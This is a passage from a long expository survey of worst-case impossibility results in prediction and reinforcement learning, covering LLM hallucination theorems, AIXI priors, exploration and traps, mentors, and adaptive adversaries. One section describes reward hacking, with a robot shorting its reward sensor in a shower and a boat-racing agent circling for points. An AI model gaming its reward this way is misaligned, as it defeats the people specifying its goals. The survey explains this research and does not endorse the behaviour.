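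Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated, in the long run, on every sequence. This holds even if the sequence depends on the forecaster's method and past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on the next random draw. If the forecaster chooses at random between 49 and 51 per cent, nobody can arrange for rain exactly when the forecast is 49 per cent.

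This escapes the diagonal construction, but calibration is a weak standard. A forecast of 50 per cent for every bit of 101010… is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern.

### Keeping up with a set of experts

So far, we have measured regret against a policy that knows the whole sequence. We can instead require a predictor to do almost as well as whichever of N given predictors, called *experts*, turns out to be best. The experts may be good or bad, and the sequence may be anything.

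A simple method is to give all the experts equal weight at the start, and to reduce an expert's weight by a fixed percentage whenever it makes an error. For each bit, the predictor picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copies its guess. With a suitable percentage, the standard bound, which appears in Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), is

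expected errors ≤ errors of the best expert + √((T ln N)/2)

on every sequence of T bits. For 10,000 bits and 100 experts, an error should cost an expert about 6 per cent of its weight, and the last term is about 152. The predictor therefore makes at most about 152 more errors than the best expert, or 1.5 for every 100 bits. For a million bits the extra errors number at most about 1,517, which is only 0.15 for every 100 bits.

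The predictor must randomise here. Suppose one expert always guesses 0 and the other always guesses 1. The diagonal construction makes any deterministic predictor wrong on all T bits, but one of the experts is wrong on at most half of them.

The diagonal construction still works against the randomised method. Always choosing the bit the method is less likely to predict forces at least 5,000 expected errors in 10,000 bits. The bound then implies that even the best of the hundred experts makes at least 4,848 errors. Any sequence that defeats the combined predictor must therefore defeat all its experts almost as badly. Such a sequence may still follow a simple pattern that none of the experts can detect, so the value of the guarantee depends on the choice of experts.

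### Solomonoff's incomputable predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed several universal methods of prediction, one of which is a mixture whose experts include every computable predictor. Each expert gives a probability for the next bit, and the mixture takes a weighted average of these probabilities. It then increases the weights of the experts that gave the actual bit a high probability.

Sterkenburg derives a guarantee for such mixtures under *logarithmic loss*. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred has a loss of −log₂ q. The loss is 0 for a confident correct forecast, 1 for a forecast of one half, and larger still for a confident wrong one. Let w(i) be the initial weight of predictor i. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a weighted sum over all the predictors, so it is at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives. Taking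 logarithms,

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/w(i))

on every sequence. If predictor i started with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 10, however long the sequence. The mixture gives its forecasts as probabilities, so it has no need to randomise.

This is consistent with Putnam's argument because the mixture is incomputable, as Solomonoff himself noted. If the mixture were computable, somebody could use the diagonal construction to compute a sequence in which the mixture gives each bit a probability of at most one half. The mixture would lose at least 1 on each bit, or at least T over T bits. But some predictor in the pool would generate this computable sequence and have no loss on it, so the mixture's extra loss would eventually exceed the fixed limit log₂(1/w(i)).

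Solomonoff's mixture does almost as well as any program on any sequence, but no program can compute it. Sterkenburg observes that the mixture is therefore not a possible predictor if only computable methods count. He presents a later framework, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous, as an attempt to avoid this conflict. He concludes that a generalised form of Putnam's argument defeats that attempt too.

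### Are errors inevitable for language models?

Recent papers apply the same construction to large language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers say that a model *hallucinates* when it produces plausible but false statements. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function from prompts to answers, and the truth as another function that gives the one correct answer to each prompt. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, it still answers at least one prompt incorrectly.

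Their first theorem covers any set of models that a program can list, such as all models whose running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the prompt. The proof uses a table with a row for each model at each stage of its training and a column for each prompt. It defines the correct answer to the first prompt to differ from the first row's answer, the correct answer to the second prompt to differ from the second row's, and so on down the diagonal. These correct answers are computable, and every row gets at least one prompt wrong. (Georg Cantor used such a diagonal to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.) In a stronger version, the correct answer to the nth prompt differs from the answers of all the first n rows, so each model is wrong on all but finitely many prompts.

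The proofs are sound, but they define the truth to differ from the models' answers, and nothing connects that truth with the questions people ask. For any particular computable truth, there is a program that answers every question correctly, though it may be slow. Xu and his co-authors nevertheless told Scientific American, for its article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, that for any such model there is "a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The part identified by the theorem belongs to the set of all computable functions. Applying the result to the real world requires the further assumption that some actual subject matter behaves like the constructed truth. Xu and colleagues make this step by treating their formal world as part of the real one and by considering models used as general problem solvers. No model is a general problem solver if that means it can learn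 every computable function, but a model can be useful without meeting that definition.

Their theorem does not apply to a model that never answers, since it never hallucinates, or to models that receive information about the truth from outside their training examples, for instance from a database. But adding a fixed program such as a calculator does not escape the theorem, because the model and the program together form another computable function, and the diagonal construction can produce a truth that this function gets wrong.

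Some real problems defeat every program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, so any model that always answers is wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a list of the correct answers for those cases would solve the halting problem.

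A single environment can be bad for every computable agent. The best policy for it exists as a mathematical function, but no computer can compute it.

Mohsin and colleagues argue that such limits matter in practice because users ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. But a model could be right about every loop in ordinary software and still be wrong about infinitely many contrived loops.

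A guarantee of infinitely many errors can be weak in another way too, because those errors may make up a vanishing share of the prompts. Mohsin and colleagues also state that a single computable truth makes every model in a list wrong infinitely often. Their printed proof contains a slip, because its formula for choosing which model to contradict picks each model only once and so guarantees only one error per model. The stronger construction by Xu and colleagues does guarantee infinitely many. The slip is also easy to repair by contradicting model 1, then models 1 and 2, then models 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Every model then has infinitely many guaranteed errors, even if all the answers are "yes" or "no". But model 1 has only 100 guaranteed errors among the first 5,050 prompts, or about 2 per cent, and this share shrinks towards zero as the list continues.

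### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this point formally in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the diagonal result by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. They then show that, for any ground truth, enough correct training examples can make a model's probability of error arbitrarily small, provided that the prompts it receives in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

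Both results can hold because an infinite set may have a very small probability. If the first prompt in a list has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, then the prompts after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million. A model that is wrong on all of them makes infinitely many errors, but users will rarely see one.

The proof uses a program that stores every training prompt with its answer, repeats the stored answer if the prompt comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long prompts are rare under any distribution, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the program memorises almost everything that is likely to come up. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the program, but it is enough to show that the diagonal theorem does not imply a noticeable error rate. Xu and colleagues had listed the lack of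 a probabilistic perspective among the limitations of their work.

A program that learns by rote may need to see a large share of all possible strings, and with 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about language, the data needed grows exponentially with string length for every learner. If nothing limits how long the prompts tend to be, no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution, because for any learner and any number of examples, some ground truth and some distribution give an expected error rate of at least one half. The proof uses a version of the finite-sample theorem from the previous section. Lack of data is therefore a more serious obstacle than the diagonal construction, and how serious it is depends on how much structure real questions have.

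Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm is the cause. This is a convincing reply to the diagonal argument, but it is not evidence that current models have a negligible error rate, because their training data contain mistakes and users' questions may not resemble that data.

Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an inevitability result without a diagonal construction. It treats a model's components as bidders competing to influence the answer. When they contest a fact that they all hold, no way of combining them can at once be truthful, avoid adding unsupported confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best answer. Karpowicz stresses that this does not prove that every model or every query must fail, and the excess confidence may accompany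 a correct answer.

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, come closer to a claim about rates. They consider arbitrary facts, whose truth a model cannot infer from its training data. As Karpowicz summarises their result, a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate no lower than the fraction of facts that appeared exactly once in training. More data can reduce that fraction, so the result is compatible with that of Suzuki and colleagues. Unlike a diagonal construction, it relates the expected number of errors to something developers can measure.

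## Worst cases for agents whose mistakes cannot be undone

A program that predicts a sequence sees the next bit regardless of its guess, so it can also tell how every other guess would have done. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. To learn what a different action would do, it has to take that action, and it can't go back if the action takes it over a cliff or through a one-way door. Solomonoff's mixture can start with poor weights because the data will correct them after a limited amount of prediction error. An agent partly chooses its own data, so it may never see the evidence that would correct a mistake, or may see it too late.

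### An agent with the wrong prior

The best-known idealised agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. AIXI starts with a *prior*, which gives every computable environment a positive weight and usually favours simple ones. It updates these weights with each observation, as Solomonoff's mixture does, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture, called ξ. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a model of what an agent might do with unlimited computation.

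AIXI *discounts* future rewards, which means that later rewards count for less and even an endless series of them has a finite total. For such agents, the value V(π, μ) of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected total discounted reward, rescaled so that 0 means no reward ever and 1 means the maximum reward in every round.

How simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it. This hardly matters for prediction, because changing the language changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language can matter a great deal for AIXI.

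Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. Call it Hell(π). A *dogmatic prior* weights Hell(π) and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. As long as the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change this ratio. Continuing with π has the same value under both. Any other action earns nothing in Hell(π) and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most

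ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects doing so to yield a value above ε. With ε at 0.01, it is about 99 per cent certain that any departure from π leads to hell, and it departs only if the value of π falls to 0.01 or below. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, it earns 1/3 per bit, which is enough to keep AIXI following π even though a coin-flipper would do better. AIXI could refute its belief in hell by departing from π once, but it never does.

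The theorem shows that bad priors exist, not that AIXI would behave like this under an ordinary one. But it is hard to define "ordinary" in a way that excludes dogmatic priors. With ε at 0.01, a language that produces a dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to run any program in the original language. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations to and from some reference language, but point out that someone would still have to choose the reference language. The theorem also does not hold for an agent that cares only about its next reward, because threats about later rewards cannot influence it.

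The same problem affects a proposed definition of intelligence, which makes an agent's score depend on the choice of prior, or "measure-relative" in Belot's terms. Shane Legg and Hutter had suggested scoring an agent by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior of this kind. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the same test. Leike and Hutter also show how to lower AIXI's score by changing the test instead of the agent. They give almost all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum.

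### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. The standard therefore can't distinguish between policies in such a class, though it might seem more objective than standards that use weights.

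If a rival policy σ beats π in some environment, there must be a history that both policies can reach and after which they take different actions. We can then construct an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes π's action, and zero forever otherwise. π beats σ in this environment, so σ does not Pareto dominate π. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of π. Different rivals may require different buddy environments, so π's Pareto optimality can depend on a whole set of them. For example, a policy that never moves is Pareto optimal because, for every rival that moves at some point, some environment rewards staying still at that point.

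A program for a buddy environment needs only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. Buddy environments are also simple enough that the theorem holds for much smaller classes of environments.

The result says only that no policy dominates any other, and nothing about how often each one fails.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no optimality property left that was both objective and non-trivial. Only one standard in their survey seemed both demanding and attainable. It concerns long-run performance, and Laurent Orseau had shown in 2010 that AIXI does not meet it.

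### Learning to act optimally in the long run

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. Both use the gap, at each round, between the value of the best policy from then on and the value of the agent's own policy, given the history the agent has actually produced. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, the average gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that the fraction of rounds they affect shrinks to zero.

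Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discounting is computable, as all the usual kinds are. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run puts its value below the best possible. A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes such a run, so its observations are the same as before and it still receives at most 1/2 per round. A policy that always chose "down" would have a value of at least 3/4.

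No computable policy is even weakly optimal. The proof uses diagonalization to construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. Lattimore and Hutter note that this environment is about as complex as the policy. They consider this a problem if the world is adversarial, but not in general.

An incomputable policy can be weakly optimal if discounting is *geometric*, so that each round counts for a fixed fraction of the round before. Lattimore and Hutter's example uses a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In round t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts grow long enough to reveal anything within the agent's planning horizon, but become so rare that they barely reduce the agent's average performance. With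 natural logarithms, they would take up roughly 100 of the first million rounds.

Some agents look too far ahead to be weakly optimal. If round k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any round t, half of the remaining weight lies from round 2t onwards. After a million rounds, an agent has to plan about a million rounds ahead, and it may have to explore for that long to detect a distant reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this kind of discounting.

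### How a strongly optimal agent became possible

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, nevertheless presented an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions:

| | Impossibility proof of Lattimore and Hutter | Inq, by Cohen and colleagues |
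|---|---|---|
| Environments | Deterministic, computable | All computable, including random ones |
| Policy | Deterministic | Randomised |
| Discounting | Any computable kind | The planning horizon must not keep growing |
| Gap to the best policy | Fails to shrink to zero in some environment | Shrinks to zero with probability 1 |

Both results cover geometric discounting, so the difference between them comes from randomisation. When a deterministic policy begins a long run of "down", its value drops at once. A randomised policy can make such runs infinitely often while its expected value hardly falls, because it can give each run a small and shrinking probability. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores less and less often but never stops for good, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

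Inq decides when to explore by considering "expeditions" of every length and calculating how much it expects each one to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. The larger the expected change, the more likely Inq is to take each step of the expedition. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. As it does, Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action within its horizon.

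Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent could achieve this if its horizon kept growing. Inq is incomputable, and they note that the diagonal argument extends to randomised policies, so no computable agent can match Inq in this class.

### Asymptotic optimality and ruin

Both versions of asymptotic optimality require only the best performance that is still possible. An agent that destroys itself in the first round and receives nothing afterwards therefore counts as strongly optimal, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledged in 2019. Their 2020 paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proves that asymptotically optimal agents do end up destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous environments.

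The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value close to 1. It applies to any event the agent might cause, such as its own destruction. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which following a certain computable plan for a fixed number of rounds would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense.

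The main step of the proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose that it tries a plan ten times in a recurring kind of situation and then never tries it again. Some other computable environment has behaved identically so far but would give the maximum reward forever after an eleventh attempt. A strongly optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, and only an eleventh attempt can show which environment it is in. The same reasoning then applies to a twelfth. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 0.00005, and its probability of surviving forever is zero. The proof assumes that the agent is not in heaven, where it would already receive almost the maximum reward and have nothing to gain from another attempt. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and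 the Thompson sampling agent of Leike and colleagues, try everything even without this assumption.

For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the share of rounds in which it is available tends to zero.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it escapes destruction only because destruction has become inaccessible to it. They chose the word because almost any useful capacity in the real world brings some means of self-destruction. They give the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. Incapacitation may also be harmless if somebody has made the agent's surroundings safe.

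The theorem also does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so it is not a forecast about existing machines. It is still a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous places. Other familiar goals are no safer. Sublinear regret is an even stricter standard, because it compares the agent's performance with what was possible at the start.

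AIXI may avoid this because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that round never coming, and it values a reward in each round at 90 per cent of the same reward one round earlier. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and receives nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops below 1 per cent. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent chooses the certain 1/2 from then on.

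If a better reward becomes available in round 200, an agent that has already stopped exploring will never find it. An agent that keeps exploring would find it, but in a world with traps it would also eventually fall into one. AIXI's readiness to stop exploring can help it survive, but also lets a dogmatic prior keep it on a foolish policy.

### Mentors and pessimistic agents

Somebody who knows the environment can help an agent avoid traps that it could not discover safely on its own. For example, a supervisor can block dangerous actions just before the agent takes them. Cohen and colleagues think this is the better solution if the supervisor can recognise the danger. But a person may avoid a hazardous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began to carry it out.

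Their own agent, Mentee, instead lets a mentor act in its place whenever it explores. It hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. If the horizon stays bounded and the mentor's true policy is among those that Mentee considers possible, then with probability 1:

- the probability of handing over control falls to zero;
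- Mentee's value eventually comes to at least match the mentor's, and it may exceed it.

The second guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality, since a poor mentor sets a low standard. It also does not make Mentee safe overall. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it could still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief about what is best.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of rounds. The method can therefore work when the mentor knows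 every trap, but that is a generous assumption outside a small grid.

Kosoy obtained a stronger guarantee under narrower conditions. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent can see the complete state, there are finitely many states, and the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. The agent takes an action only in states where it has seen the mentor take it, and its total regret is finite. The method relies on states that recur, so it doesn't apply to environments where every situation is new.

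An agent can also be cautious on its own. A *pessimistic* agent applies Wald's rule to a set of plausible environments, choosing the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2, and an untried one gives 1 with probability 0.99 but leads to a trap with probability 0.01. An agent that maximises expected reward tries the new action, but a pessimistic agent avoids it unless it ignores probabilities as small as 0.01.

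The set is hard to choose. If it contains every computable environment, each action leads to hell in some of them, and pessimism gives no reason to prefer one action to another. If the set is too small, it may leave out the environment with the real trap. A pessimistic agent also has little reason to explore, so it may never improve. For this reason, Michael Cohen and Hutter combine pessimism with a mentor in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They show that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause kinds of events that have never happened before, and that it will still eventually do at least as well as the mentor. The result again depends on an assumption about which environments the agent considers.

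### When the observed reward may be wrong

All of these agents can trust the rewards they observe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but a *corruption function* may alter the reward the agent sees. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

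Regret now means lost true reward. If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then for every policy π,

W(π) ≥ ½ × max over σ of W(σ),

where W is again worst-case regret. Even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, while the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two environments add up to t over t rounds. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in μ and m the least. In the mirror image, the most that any policy could earn is t − m. If the agent earns G in μ, it earns t − G in the mirror image, and its two regrets add up to

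(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G)) = M − m.

The agent's regret must therefore be at least (M − m)/2 in either μ or its mirror image. Choosing the μ with the largest M − m gives the theorem, because that difference is the worst-case regret of the worst policy. If the best policy in μ earns 100 and the worst earns 0, every agent has a regret of at least 50 in μ or in its mirror image.

The arithmetic is the same as for the final doors, but the theorem holds even without traps. The robot could leave the shower at any time and bake cakes instead, but it cannot find out whether the shower reward or the cake reward is the false one. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward.

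Some assumptions that seem reasonable are not enough to restore that connection. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments in which only two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely between states and stay where it likes, and many states have high true rewards. An agent that maximises observed reward still does almost as badly as possible in at least one of these environments. So does a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, for nearly any prior. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, but some environment that would have produced the same observations gives that state the lowest true reward and another state the highest. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the long-run loss is 0.99 per round out of a maximum of 1.

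In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so its only information about a corrupt state's reward comes from that state. *Decoupled* feedback helps because the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, perhaps from a supervisor's evaluation or by watching what an expert avoids. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt, and that the agent can check each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. If two states may be corrupt, for instance, reports from five different states include at least three correct ones, so a majority vote gives the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if the agent can always get from any state to any other, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time and the Bayesian agent has sublinear regret.

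The assumption is plausible for faulty sensors, which may distort what the agent sees in one place but not in another. It is less plausible for a supervisor with a consistent bias, who would make the same mistake wherever the agent was, so five reports would be no better than one.

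## Environments and opponents that respond to the agent's policy

All the environments so far react only to the agent's actions. Constructing the diagonal sequence or Hell(π) for a policy π requires knowing π, but the finished environment treats any two agents alike if they take the same actions. A *policy-dependent* environment can also respond to the policy itself, including the probabilities of actions the agent doesn't take and what it would do in situations that never arise.

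If the class contains every environment that responds to the agent's policy, each agent fails in at least one of them for a trivial reason. For any policy π, one environment gives π a reward of 0 in every round and gives every other policy a reward of 1. Over T rounds, the regret of π is then T, the largest possible. Randomising halved the worst case at the final doors, but it doesn't help here because the reward depends on the agent's probabilities, not on the outcome of its coin flip.

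### The fairness objection

One objection is that such an environment tests an agent's identity rather than its competence. Two agents could take the same actions and get opposite rewards, and no action would have let the failing agent succeed.

Philosophers have had the same dispute about decision theories, which are general rules for choosing rationally. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes one such rule, concedes that no rule does best everywhere, because a mind reader could pay people for following a rival rule. It suggests comparing rules only on *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem.

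This condition excludes an environment that punishes π for being π, but not diagonal constructions. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) constructs a problem for any decision theory X. An agent may take only one of two boxes and knows how they are filled. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and contains $2,000 if X does not. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, but anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, but anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. Whoever fills the boxes needs to work out what X recommends but doesn't need to know who will choose, and everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount.

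*Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular agent. The paper calls the game intuitively unfair to that agent and suggests a rival should instead face a version that targets the rival. But it says nobody knows how to define such a version in general.

Skalse discusses two other replies. The first is that a follower of X faces a different problem from everyone else, because somebody who knows that they follow X can predict their own choice and so has different beliefs. Accepting this reply would also rule out some familiar comparisons between decision theories. The second reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would have got nothing if it had recommended the opaque one. This reply has some force because, as with regret in general, the example shows that somebody could have done better,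 but not that a follower of X could have.

The fairness objection is therefore a good reason to ignore environments that punish an agent for its identity, but it does not affect the earlier theorems, because the environments in the final doors and finite-sample results respond only to actions or to nothing.

### Why policies matter in practice

Excluding all policy-dependent environments would go too far, because people and markets respond to policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they behave the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving probably looks better. But if thousands of such cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut these cars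 off. Journeys become slower and some of the safety benefit disappears. Choosing at random each day correctly measured the effect of one careful day, but not the effect of always driving carefully.

The other drivers can infer the car's policy from its past behaviour without reading its software. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decisions with judging it by its reputation. People who respond to a reputation are responding to past actions, so such an environment still fits the ordinary definition.

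Some opponents respond to what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay. Each victim can pay $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 in damage. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Paying is still much cheaper than refusing once a threat has arrived.

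An agent may also benefit from an environment that can read its policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs that can read each other's source code before they play. These programs can cooperate with each other without being identical, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

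### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Suppose now that an opponent sets the loss for each action in each round, between 0 and 1, and can base it on all the agent's past actions. Researchers usually measure *external regret*, which compares the agent's loss with that of the best single action while holding the opponent's past reactions fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the agent's actual moves while the agent plays different ones.

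An agent can even achieve low external regret by making the alternatives as bad as its own choice. If an action causes the opponent to impose the maximum loss on every action in the next round, an agent that keeps repeating it has almost no external regret, because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which also takes into account how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative:

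policy regret = expected loss of the agent − (min over actions y of the loss from playing y in every round).

The regret R(π, μ) defined earlier already works this way, because V(π′, μ) is what π′ would have earned if it had acted from the first round. Policy regret limits the comparison to policies that always repeat one action.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. To prove this, Arora and colleagues let y be an action that the agent takes in the first round with probability p > 0. Every action has a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, every action has a loss of 1 if the agent's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas repeating any other action from the start would have given a loss of 0. The agent's policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), although its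 external regret is zero.

With two actions, one must have a probability of at least 1/2, so this is essentially the choice between the final doors. The opponent remembers the first action forever, so the agent can't undo it. The regret can be larger with more actions. If there are ten and the opponent punishes every first action except the one the agent is least likely to take, the agent's policy regret is at least 0.9(T − 1).

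### What a limited memory restores

The guarantee returns if the opponent's losses depend only on the agent's current action and its last m actions. Arora and colleagues start with any algorithm whose external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. The algorithm chooses one action per batch, repeats it throughout, and then learns only its average loss. The policy regret is at most

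τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by the batch length. The second accounts for up to m rounds at the start of each batch in which the opponent's response can still depend on actions from before the batch. The third covers any rounds left over at the end.

For example, suppose there are two actions and the opponent remembers 10 rounds. With the standard algorithm EXP3 and batches of 100 rounds, the regret bound over a million rounds is about 131,000, or 0.13 per round. Over a billion rounds, with batches of 1,000, the bound per round falls to 0.013. The total bound grows sublinearly, as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

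An opponent with limited memory can't create traps, because it eventually forgets each of the agent's mistakes. Arora and colleagues compare this memory limit with the assumption in Ryabko and Hutter's *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) that an agent can recover quickly from its mistakes.

The two kinds of regret can differ even when the opponent's memory is short. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the last two actions were different, the player earns nothing. Each reward of 1 is followed by a 0, so no policy averages more than 1/2 in the long run. Repeating one action forever achieves this average, so its policy regret is zero. Its external regret over T rounds is about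 T/2, because switching in any single round would have earned 1 instead of 1/2.

The same paper argues that real opponents usually pursue their own interests rather than simply trying to harm the agent. If both players use algorithms with sublinear external regret, and neither algorithm changes its play much in response to a few recent moves, both players also have sublinear policy regret.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study more complicated games, whose state changes during play. Even if the opponent has a limited memory, learning can require too much data when the agent has exponentially many strategies to try. Their algorithms achieve policy regret proportional to √T if the opponent also responds to similar strategies in similar ways. Drivers plausibly meet this condition, since a slightly more cautious car will probably get only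 a slightly different reaction.

### Learners that compare actions instead of policies

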